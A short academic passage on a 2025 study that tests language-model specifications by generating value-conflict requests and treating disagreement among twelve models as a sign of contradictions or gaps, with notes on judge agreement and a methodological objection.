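This method looks for conflicts but not for gaps, which can't be found as empty rows when there is no table. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for both indirectly. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, gave them to twelve models, and treated strong disagreement as a sign of a problem in the specification. When OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly, AI judges found fault with all five answers in 5.1 percent of sampled cases, compared with 1.1 percent for requests chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues also read individual cases and found contradictory principles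 and passages too general to distinguish a helpful refusal from a bare one. However, the three AI judges had a kappa of only .42, partly because they read the same principles differently. Xie and colleagues also object that models may disagree because of how a company trained them rather than because of the text, while a contradiction that every model resolves the same way would produce no disagreement.
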